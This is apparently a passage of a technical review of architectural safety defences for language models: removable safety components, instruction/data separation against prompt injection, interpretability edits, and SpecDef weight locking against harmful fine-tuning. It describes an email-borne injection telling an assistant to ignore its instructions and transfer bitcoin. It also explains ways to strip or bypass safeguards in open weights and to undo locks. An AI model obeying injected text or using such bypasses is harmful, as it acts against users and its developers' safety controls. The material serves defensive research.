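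aₗ = (1/N) Σ hₗ(xᵢ)

The hypernetwork learns to turn these averages into the weights of a suitable side network. One part of its loss measures how far the generated weights are from those of the directly trained side network. The other parts measure classification errors on the calibration requests and on separate requests.

For a new fine-tuned model, a developer only has to record the fingerprint and run the hypernetwork once. The hypernetwork generates a network with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the model. When this network scores a request as safe, the answer is exactly what the fine-tuned model would have given.

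*HyperSafe* reduced the share of harmful answers from between 19% and 31% to below 1% in every tested version of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all fine-tuned on data not used to train the hypernetwork. Accuracy on the models' own tasks stayed within 1% on average, though this is a weak test of over-refusal. All the models were fine-tuned with the same LoRA recipe, so the result may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

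### How much fine-tuning do these components avoid?

Only AlphaSteer uses no gradient descent. But it still learns from examples, and having too few can damage it as badly as poor training data can damage a fine-tuned model.

*UpSafe°C* and the adapters of Krishna and colleagues use ordinary training methods, but only on new parameters. Training therefore can't overwrite the original weights, and if a detector wrongly flags exam questions, a developer can retrain just the detector.

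*HyperSafe* moves the training to an earlier stage. A company that downloads the hypernetwork needs no gradient descent or harmful examples, but someone has already trained a side network for each of the original fine-tuned models, and then the hypernetwork. This could save work for a popular model with hundreds of fine-tuned versions, but for a single model, training one side network directly would be simpler.

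### What happens if someone leaves the component out?

All four designs keep the original network intact inside the altered one. A developer can therefore restore the original exactly if the added component malfunctions, or replace the component when a new jailbreak appears. Restoring the original model after ordinary fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

If the weights are published, everyone else can restore the original model too, by skipping the multiplication by Δ, sending every token to E₀, setting λ to 1, or ignoring the side network's score. These changes require no training or harmful data and don't reduce the model's abilities. *UpSafe°C* includes a control for this, τ. When asked how to attack a utility company's software, a reasoning model in one of the paper's examples refused at τ = 1 but described an attack at τ = 0.1.

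How much safety remains without the added component depends on the original model. Llama-3.1-8B without AlphaSteer still refuses about half of the jailbreaks in the test. Zephyr without its adapters has very little safety training.

Removing a component can also leave a model that is easier to misuse than the original. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on harmful answers, froze them, and then trained only a router to combine the adapters so that the model gave safe and informative answers. Training the router on 800 safe examples raised Mistral-7B's share of safe answers from 17% to 91%. But if such a system were published, anyone could bypass the router, switch on a single adapter and have a model fine-tuned to give harmful answers.

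This weakness is hard to fix without losing the advantage. A bypass keeps answers to harmless requests exactly the same because the original model produces them, so the published files must contain everything needed to run that model on harmful requests too. A developer could train the remaining weights to depend on the added component, so that the model fails without it. The files would then no longer contain the original model, but the retrained model's abilities would again depend on how well the training went.

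Detachable components are therefore much better suited to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where users can't reach the router or the side network. In an open-weight model, they can still help a company that wants its fine-tuned chatbot to refuse harmful requests and has no reason to remove the safeguard. But they are easier to remove than refusals stored in the weights, since even deleting the refusal direction requires finding it first.

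## Which structural changes need retraining before the model works again?

Adding safety experts or side networks leaves a working model in place while the new parts learn. Developers would also like to build in a firm boundary between instructions and data, and an internal structure that people can inspect. So far, researchers have added these properties to trained models only by training them further. Some of the changes disrupt the model's existing computation, so it needs training to restore its performance. Others can be added without disrupting anything, but have no effect until training begins.

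### Why models confuse data with instructions

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find an invitation to a talk. The software combines the request and the emails into one sequence of tokens. If one email contains text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and transfer a bitcoin, the model may do so. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the user types the malicious text, for example to bypass the developer's instructions.

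A standard transformer gives the word "transfer" the same starting vector whether it appears in a request or an email, so the model has to infer from context which text to follow. Developers often add markers or written warnings around the data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful but says they don't create a hard security boundary.

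An obvious alternative is to give the two kinds of text different vectors. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector to each token according to its role:

x = token embedding + segment embedding of its role

The design adds one learned vector for each of four roles: system instructions, user instructions, data and the model's own output. In a model with a width of 4,096, this adds only 16,384 numbers. If the new vectors started at zero, the model would behave exactly as before, so it would be just as easy to trick. Wu and colleagues trained the vectors together with all the model's other weights for three passes through the data. They reported average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% on one set of attacks and 18.68% on another. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second table of learned vectors to the design.

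### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. They split each data token's embedding into pairs of coordinates and turn every pair by an angle θ:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

At 90°, this is (−x₂, x₁), so (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector is the same length as the old one and at right angles to it. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. The software around the model labels each token as instruction or data. For example, an email client marks every email as data, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation by changing the wording.

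Before retraining, the altered model gives exactly its old output on a prompt without any data. But where a prompt contains data, the original weights receive vectors at right angles to those they were trained on. Zverev and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the weights for three epochs on 51,800 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained an attack. This took at most two to three hours per model on eight H100 graphics cards.

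To measure the boundary, they used 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. They inserted an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into the instruction part and then into the data part. A model with a good boundary follows the probe in the first case and ignores it in the second:

separation score = (probes followed as instructions but ignored as data) / (probes followed as instructions)

The table compares an unmodified architecture, segment embeddings and ASIDE, in that order. All three had the same training data, and the unmodified models also had special markers and a written explanation of which part was data. "Probes followed" is the share of probes in the instruction part that the model followed. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model preferred the model's answers over GPT-3.5's.

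| Model | Separation score | Probes followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.7 / 68.5 / 81.0 | 38.8 / 36.8 / 39.1 | 80.3 / 83.3 / 78.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3 / 62.2 / 80.9 | 60.3 / 64.9 / 61.9 | 81.3 / 84.3 / 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 / 41.9 / 64.1 | 71.7 / 71.3 / 72.6 | 85.3 / 89.1 / 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 / 34.7 / 71.4 | 58.9 / 57.3 / 66.3 | 76.3 / 84.0 / 76.1 |

ASIDE improved separation in all six models tested, by 12.3 to 44.1 points over the unmodified architecture. Its effect on usefulness was mostly small, except in two models not shown in the table. Llama-3.1-8B followed 63.0% of probes in the instruction part, down from 70.3%, and Mistral-7B followed 25.3%, down from 45.0%. Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, but that score was calculated from only the quarter of pairs where the model followed the probe in the instruction part. Zverev and colleagues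 think Mistral's drop in usefulness reflects a brittle measure, since its AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

Attacks also became less successful. In one test with malicious instructions hidden in text, the models followed 4.9% of them on average, compared with 14.7% for the unmodified architecture. In another, where the injected instruction is to print "hacked", the average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The drop varied widely by model. Mistral's rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6%, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. Against direct injection, ASIDE lowered attack success by about nine percentage points on two tests, by less than three on a third, and not at all on a fourth.

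Zverev and colleagues found that segment embeddings raised the share of failed attacks on Llama-2-13B only from 54.7% to 55.8%. This conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same family of attacks. Attack examples in the training data can't fully explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues also reported gains without them. The strength of the baseline may matter more, since its markers and written explanation already help the model a lot.

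**The angle of rotation matters.** Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with eight angles from 22.5° to 180°. The separation score peaked at 71.4% with a 90° rotation. Distance from the original embedding can't fully explain this, because a 180° rotation moves a vector further than a 90° one. A 180° rotation also leaves the vector on the same line with its sign reversed, which may make it harder for later layers to keep the two roles apart. The team varied the angle only on this model.

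### A readable label is not enough

Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens inside Llama-3.1-8B. At the embedding layer, the probes were 100% accurate with both ASIDE and segment embeddings. In later layers, accuracy with segment embeddings fell to about the level of the unmodified model, while accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest. Segment embeddings therefore marked the two kinds of token clearly, but the model hardly used this information to resist attacks.

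The trained ASIDE model uses its label. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with a probe in the data and gave the probe's tokens ordinary instruction embeddings, changing nothing else. The model then followed the probe almost twice as often.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a limit on what a model can infer without such labels. Suppose a classifier sees one internal vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

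½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same vector, and 0 if they produce every vector equally often. In a standard model, words that occur in both kinds of text have identical embeddings, so the error can't be zero. ASIDE removes nearly all of this overlap at the first layer, yet some attacks still succeed, because the model's later layers still have to learn what to do with the difference.

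Pant and colleagues also argue that no finite amount of training can guarantee the right response to every rewording of an attack. Their result doesn't cover designs that enforce the separation, such as attention masks that block untrusted text from the parts of the computation that control actions, or a separate program that authorises those actions.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, move closer to such a mask. They add learned vectors for four sources of text, and also change the attention score between tokens i and j:

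score = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + B(source of i, source of j)

The first term is the usual attention score. B starts at a large negative number, −δ, when the user's or assistant's tokens attend to untrusted text, and at zero otherwise. With δ = 5, this makes an untrusted token's weight before rescaling about 150 times smaller than it would be without B.

The new parts change the activations that the original weights were trained to process, so the model has to relearn ordinary tasks. Zhang, Huang and Gu first trained it on 105,000 general examples, then on 60,200 examples that taught it to ignore untrusted instructions. They report that attacks almost never succeeded and that the model's answers were about as good as the original model's.

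However, the labels in their second training set and the matching test set are unrealistically precise. They mark the injected instruction as untrusted but the document around it as trusted. A real email client can't label text this way unless it has already found the attack. If it marks the whole email as untrusted instead, the bias also suppresses the text the model needs to read.

### Removing layer normalisation

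Researchers who inspect models want to measure how much each attention head or MLP contributes to the next token's score. Normalisation makes this harder, even though the residual stream is a sum of these contributions. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the stream by a number that depends on all the contributions, so removing one also rescales the others.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, first removed this step from the smallest GPT-2 model, using 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replace the standard deviation σ of each token's vector with a constant, σ̄, the average over many tokens:

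(x − μ)/σ · γ + β → (x − μ)/σ̄ · γ + β

Here μ is the mean of the vector, and γ and β are weights that the model already has. The right-hand side is linear apart from the added constant β. The two sides are equal only for tokens whose vectors have a standard deviation of σ̄. The first token in a GPT-2 text is far from meeting this condition, because its vector is nearly ten times as long as the others.

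Replacing every normalisation layer at once damages the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replace them one at a time and fine-tune the model in between. They also add a penalty for differences in σ between tokens. The process takes 300 to 800 training steps. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset, where lower is better.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | Fine-tuned, normalisation removed |
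|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 |

The models without normalisation beat the originals only because they had extra training on this kind of text. Their loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of models that had the same fine-tuning but kept normalisation, which corresponds to a perplexity 1% to 7% higher. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

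Average loss can also hide rare failures. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the largest altered model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. A very small number of sequences caused this difference, and the median losses were similar, at 1.09 and 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues removed sequences containing tokens absent from OpenWebText, the gap shrank to 0.03.

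**Removing normalisation made one common estimate exact.** A shortcut for estimating an attention head's direct effect on the next-token scores treats the final normalisation as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% of the size of the true effect. Without normalisation, the error is zero because there is nothing left to approximate. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing activations deeper in the network, became no more accurate. The altered models were also overconfident, partly because certain neurons regulate confidence through normalisation and stopped having any effect. Studying the altered models would therefore reveal little about why the original model is confident.

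### Making attention sparse

In an ordinary attention head, each token takes at least a little information from every earlier token. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, train existing models to use far fewer of these connections. They add a gate to each one:

Aᵢⱼ = 1 with probability sigmoid(qᵢ·kⱼ), otherwise 0

output = [A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)]V

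A gate set to 0 lets no information through. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's loss. An automatic multiplier reduces the pressure to close gates when the loss is above the limit and increases it when the loss is below.

A developer could start with nearly all gates open by adding a large positive number inside the sigmoid. The model would then compute almost what it did before, but it would be no easier to inspect. Draye and colleagues found this precaution unnecessary, because the models recovered quickly from the initial disturbance without it.

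Retraining takes much longer than it does for normalisation. GPT-2 Small needed 1.2 million steps, or seven days on one H100. OLMo-7B, a larger model trained with LoRA, needed 400,000 steps over 14 days. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29. Only 0.22% of the connections remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, though a preliminary test on a one-billion-parameter Llama with longer texts found almost no loss in the model's ability to retrieve information.

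Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention heads or connections that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on several simple tasks. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. To repeat a string of letters, for example, the sparse GPT-2 needed nine heads instead of 61. A more detailed analysis, which traces how features influence each other, took minutes instead of hours.

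The sparse model keeps only some of the important parts of the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the sparse and original GPT-2 overlapped by only 40% to 50%. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. An explanation of the sparse model therefore applies mainly to that model, and a developer who wants the benefit would have to deploy the sparse model instead of the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation.

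### Linking a readable model to the original

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, try to explain an existing model without altering it. They start with transformers in which most weights are zero, trained from scratch on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The parts needed for a simple task are about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. One model uses nine connections to decide whether a string should end in a single or double quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those of ordinary models.

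Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace ordinary models. Gao and colleagues instead train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention part and MLP. Training rewards accurate translation and rewards the sparse model for matching the ordinary model's predictions when the two are spliced together. The ordinary model's weights don't change, so its predictions don't get worse.

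The results are still preliminary and come from models with four layers. In one test, Gao and colleagues changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important behaviour such as refusal, which could make the method practical for larger models.

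### Would the new structure survive later training?

In these methods, the architectural change only makes the safety property possible, and training has to produce it. ASIDE's rotation marks the data, but the model has to learn to treat marked text differently. Gates can close connections, and training determines which ones the model can do without. Later training could therefore undo what the model learned, even if the structure stays in place.

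There seems to be no published test of this for any of these methods. The closest is a check by Zverev and colleagues on ASIDE's own fine-tuning. The early layers could have learned to rotate the data back, which would have let the model reuse its old weights and weakened the boundary. To test for this, they compared the last token's activations with those of the unmodified model. The average cosine similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended at about 0.7. With segment embeddings, it rose above 0.9. They conclude that the model doesn't unlearn the rotation, although they didn't measure how similar two separately trained unmodified models would be.

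The rotation has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning can't change it. Fine-tuning could still weaken the model's response to rotated text, especially if the new examples reward the model for following instructions inside documents. Sparse attention looks more fragile, because its gates depend on the ordinary query and key weights. Without the penalty on open gates, further training could open them again. Draye and colleagues suggest keeping the penalty during later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but haven't tested this.

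## Can rescaled weights leave the outputs alone and still obstruct retraining?

One way to keep later training from undoing a safety property is to make that training fail. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to do this by rescaling some of a finished model's weights. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), is a form of model locking in which further training should either take far too long or wreck the model.

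### Two weights with the same product

Take again the toy network with output a·b·x, and let x = 1. Suppose further training should raise the output from 1 to 2, with the loss

L = ½(ab − 2)²

The gradient is (ab − 2)b for a and (ab − 2)a for b. With a = b = 1, both gradients are −1. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, the output is still 1, but the gradient is −0.1 for a and −10 for b. The curvature, the rate at which a weight's gradient changes as that weight moves, differs even more. It is b² for a and a² for b, so rescaling changes it from 1 for both weights to 0.01 for a and 100 for b.

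The table shows the output after one step of gradient descent. The target is 2.

| Learning rate | a = b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 51.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.00 |

With the large learning rate, the rescaled network far overshoots the target. With the small one, it lands almost exactly on the target in a single step, while the original network barely moves. So far, rescaling has ruled out large learning rates but hasn't slowed retraining.

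The delay appears when the task also depends on a weight that the rescaling didn't touch. If we add a third weight c with its own loss, ½(c − 1)², each step moves c towards 1 by a fraction η (the learning rate) of the remaining distance. At η = 0.5, the distance halves with every step. But the rescaled network becomes unstable when η is above about 0.02, and at 0.02 c takes 34 steps to cover half the distance. With a = 10,000 and b = 0.0001, the limit on η falls to about 0.00000002, and covering half the distance takes about 35 million steps.

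### Curvature in a large model

In a model with many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian, with one entry for each pair of weights:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Its largest singular value, σ₁(H), is the size of the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The smoothness constant S limits the curvature everywhere. It is the smallest number for which

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ S‖θ − θ′‖

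holds for any two settings θ and θ′ of the weights, so S is at least as large as σ₁(H) at every point.

In a direction with constant curvature s, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. The best learning rate is 1/s. Between 1/s and 2/s, the weights overshoot the minimum but still converge, and above 2/s, each step takes them further away. Since the whole model normally uses one learning rate, the most sharply curved direction limits progress in all the others.

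Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training down. A defender could start the model in a poor local minimum that gradient descent can't leave, but such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find. Or the defender could move the weights far from any harmful solution, but pretrained models already start close to the solutions of most tasks. Curvature looked more promising because the known guarantees on training time depend on it. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, gradient descent needs at most about

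S²D²/ε²

steps to reach a point where the gradient is smaller than ε. Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible guarantee for methods that use only gradients on convex problems, needs at most about √(2SD²/ε) steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Multiplying S by 10,000 therefore multiplies the first figure by 100 million and the second by 100.

Both figures are upper bounds on the number of steps needed, so training may finish much sooner. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to curvature-based defences in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps. This bound depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature, so it doesn't rule out rapid progress when harmful examples still produce large gradients. The toy network behaved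 this way at a learning rate of 0.01.

### Raising curvature through one weight matrix

Computing the full Hessian of a language model is impractical, so Rosati and colleagues prove a bound that depends on a single weight matrix W. Think of how a change to one layer affects the gradient of a later layer. The signal between them passes through whatever lies in between, so that part of the Hessian can take the form AWC, where A and C contain the input, the slopes of the activation functions and other weights. In that case

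σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(W) · σₛ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

for any choice of the r-th singular value of A and the s-th of C. The cosines measure how well the directions that W stretches most line up with those that A and C pass on. If everything else stays fixed, making σ₁(W) a thousand times larger makes the bound a thousand times larger. If either cosine is zero, the bound says nothing.

The team checked the bound on tiny networks with four neurons per layer, averaging over 30 random starts. With σ₁(W) = 1, the bound averaged 0.32 and the true value averaged 1.47. With σ₁(W) = 1,000, the averages were 309 and 580.

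The theory has a gap because the bound applies to the Hessian of the network's output, while training depends on the Hessian of the loss. The loss Hessian multiplies the output's curvature by the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and this gradient shrinks as the model fits its new data. Rosati and colleagues therefore assume that training is still far from its goal. Experiments are needed to show whether the lock works on a real model.

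### Stretching a matrix and compensating for it

SpecDef uses one of the weight symmetries that let two neighbouring matrices change without changing their product. It first splits a weight matrix into its singular value decomposition:

W = UΣVᵀ

Here the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number α, which gives a new diagonal matrix Σ̃. It then replaces W with two layers, with no activation function between them:

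W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ

C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ

Since UᵀU = I, their product is the original matrix:

CW̃ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹UᵀUΣ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W

Suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone. With α = 1,000 applied to the larger singular value, W̃ multiplies the first coordinate by 3,000, and C multiplies the result by 0.001. If training then raises that 0.001 to 0.002, the two layers together multiply the first coordinate by 6 instead of 3. Adding 0.001 to the original weight would only have raised it from 3 to 3.001.

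This sensitivity matters a lot with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so each step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. A learning rate that gently adjusts W can therefore wreck the pair W̃ and C.

A user could respond by lowering the learning rate, as in the toy network, but rounding can erase very small updates. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning below a rate of about 10⁻⁶. They want α to be so large that any rate low enough to keep the model stable is too low for it to learn anything.

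The edit needs no training data, and it took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters.

### Does the locked model still work?

In the main tests, Rosati and colleagues changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random from the value and output matrices of attention and the gate matrices of the MLPs. With α at 1,000, 100,000 and one billion, scores on MMLU, WinoGrande, two other ability tests and a test of hazardous knowledge each changed by at most one point, and perplexity changed by at most 0.02. These differences come from rounding.

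The team tested whether quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, could get around the lock, and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. People routinely quantise open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware, so a locked model might be useless to many of them even if they never wanted to train it.

### Ten earlier defences in the same test

The most detailed experiment tests whether fine-tuning can restore dangerous biology knowledge. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef, with α = 10,000, to a Llama model from which a method called ELM had already removed much of this knowledge. They then trained all the weights on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and measured accuracy on 255 others. They stopped training when accuracy passed 60%, when perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510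 steps. They used five learning rates and three random seeds.

They ran the same test on ten earlier defences. The table covers six of them at three of the learning rates. It gives the number of training steps needed to pass 60% accuracy, or the final accuracy if training never passed 60%.

| Model | Starting accuracy | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama without a defence | 48% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
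| ELM | 20% | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 33% | Never (47%) | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 26% | Never (56%) | 30 | 23 |
| TAR | 29% | Never (31%) | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 23% | Never (44%) | 70 | 50 |
| Deep Ignorance | 41% | Not tested | Never (48%) | 126 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20% | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

With SpecDef, perplexity doubled within about ten steps at all five learning rates and with every seed. Accuracy ended at around 20%, slightly worse than guessing.

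All ten earlier defences failed at one or more of the learning rates, though several looked strong at the lowest. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR, reports that attackers couldn't remove its safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. That fits the result at 10⁻⁶, where TAR held for 510 steps, but at 10⁻⁵ it lasted only 66. A defender who tests a single learning rate can easily misjudge how durable a defence is. Drawing on several case studies, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too much on such defences.

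The earlier defences don't seem to work by raising curvature. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values of the defended models' weight matrices closely resembled those of the original Llama. They suspect that the defences create flat regions where training at a low learning rate makes little progress, which would explain why a higher rate defeats them.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because a collapse counts as a success for the defence. This is reasonable because an attacker wants a working model, but some of the earlier defences leave the model trainable on harmless tasks, which is harder than making all training fail.

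### When the multiplier is too small

SpecDef was less reliable against training on harmful answers. The team fine-tuned Llama on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with harmful answers, until a classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's own answers. Without SpecDef, this took 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, all three seeds collapsed at the highest of the five learning rates, but only one or two collapsed at each of the other four. Every run collapsed only when α was raised to 1,000,000.

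Repeating the experiment with newly drawn matrices gave better protection, with every run collapsing at α = 10,000. The choice of matrices probably explains part of the difference. When Rosati and colleagues altered one matrix at a time, the value and output matrices of attention gave strong protection at all three depths they tried. The MLP's "up" matrices, which the main tests left out, gave almost no protection in the middle and late layers.

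**A small multiplier can speed up retraining** because it increases the gradients without making training unstable. The clearest case is a Llama model already protected by RepNoise. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only about 10% of its answers were harmful after 2,597 steps. Adding SpecDef at α = 1,000 raised this to about 70% after 40 steps, and none of the runs collapsed. SpecDef worked much better with TAR. A developer would therefore have to test each combination and each multiplier before release.

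The method also worked on GPT-OSS-20B. The team trained the model on harmful answers with LoRA at three learning rates, and the unlocked version took 193 to 580 steps to pass 60%. Some runs at the two lower rates didn't collapse with α = 1,000, but all runs collapsed within ten steps with α = 10,000.

### Can a lower learning rate get around the lock?

The Llama tests don't establish whether rescaling the weights obstructs retraining. Rosati and colleagues chose the range of learning rates by finding which ones worked on the unlocked model, and stopped at 10⁻⁶ because that model learned too little in 510 steps at lower rates. But rescaling makes the outputs more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so the locked model might learn at rates that are too low for the original.

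An experiment suggests this can happen. The team took a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that could no longer imitate Van Gogh, locked it, and tried to teach it the style again with LoRA. The table shows one measure of how far the locked model's images fell short of those from an unlocked model that had relearned the style. Zero means the lock gave no protection.

| Multiplier α | Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
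|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 44% | −8% | −9% |
| 1,000,000 | 77% | 50% | 39% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 77% | 77% | 77% |

At α = 10,000, the lock obstructed retraining at the usual learning rate but not at the lower ones, much as in the toy network. With larger multipliers, it worked at the lower rates too. The repeated 77% figure seems to come from models that had collapsed and produced only black images.

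Image models also needed many more altered matrices. In a test of relearning nudity, an unlocked model produced 119 images containing nudity after LoRA training. Locking five matrices with α = 10,000 reduced this only to 83 on average, with large differences between seeds, but locking 25 reduced it to zero. IMMA, an earlier defence for image models, reduced it to 62.

### Optimisers that take curvature into account

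Optimisers that correct for uneven curvature might be expected to counter SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tried three of them on the biology test. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon discards the singular values of each update and keeps only its directions.

Every Sophia run collapsed at α = 1,000. AdaHessian withstood slightly more rescaling, but every run collapsed at α = 10,000. Muon withstood the most. At α = 1,000 it learned faster than on the unlocked model, and at its highest learning rate it passed 60% after an average of 140 steps instead of 316. At α = 10,000 some Muon runs at the lowest learning rate still didn't collapse, and it took α = 100,000 to stop it in every run.

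The reason appears to be where SpecDef puts the curvature. The team could compute the whole Hessian on a small problem, sorting points from two intertwined spirals. The largest new entries were off the diagonal, so they belonged to pairs of different weights. An optimiser that estimates curvature one weight at a time misses these. Even methods that use more of the Hessian did poorly. KFAC, the best optimiser on the unlocked network, fell from 84% accuracy to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Newton's method uses the full Hessian, but its speed depends on how quickly the Hessian changes from point to point, which SpecDef can also increase.

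### What it costs to undo the lock

Rosati and colleagues also prove that locks of this kind can't keep out a capable attacker. Someone who knows how the lock works can restore fast training without losing the model's abilities, but they have to train a larger model. Its size increases linearly with the number of altered matrices, but only logarithmically with the multiplier α. The defender can therefore add zeros to α with almost no effort, but each zero makes the attacker's model only a little larger.

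In a Llama model with one locked matrix, raising α from 100,000 to one billion only tripled the extra size that an attacker needed to undo the lock. A second test locked nearly every matrix in SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of harmful training. The lock itself increased the model's size from 360 million parameters to 876 million. Undoing it required a further increase of about 4 times for α = 100,000, 6 times for one million, and 10 times for ten million. This further increase grew faster with α than in the Llama test because the effects of many stretched matrices multiply.

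With the largest multiplier, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A good gaming computer can handle that. A tenfold increase for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be very expensive, but a government or a large company could afford it.

A second theorem extends the limit beyond SpecDef. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions are reasonably smooth, only the weight matrices can make curvature arbitrarily high, so a defender can't get around the limit by using the activation functions or the data instead. Rosati and colleagues conclude that stronger security requires methods that don't depend on the speed of training, and suggest specialised hardware and encryption. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues build a different kind of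 lock, DLR-Lock, from newly trained layers.

SpecDef also doesn't block any attack that avoids training the locked weights, such as jailbreaking. Deleting the refusal direction should work too, since the lock leaves the residual stream unchanged, although the team didn't test this. An attacker could also train a second model to imitate the locked one.

### Who would want a model that nobody can train?

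The remaining use is protection against accidents. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents may weaken the chatbot's refusals without noticing. If the model is locked, the bank gets an obviously broken model instead of a subtly less safe one. But the refusals survive only because the fine-tuning fails. The ability to adapt a model is one of the main reasons for publishing its weights, so the bank would probably choose another model.

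An earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025), had the more ambitious aim of preventing misuse. It describes a global lock on training and compares it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music. People can break those locks too, but anti-circumvention laws forbid it. The comparison suits a developer who wants others to run and inspect a model but not modify it. But a law would do little to deter someone who already intends to use the model for a crime.

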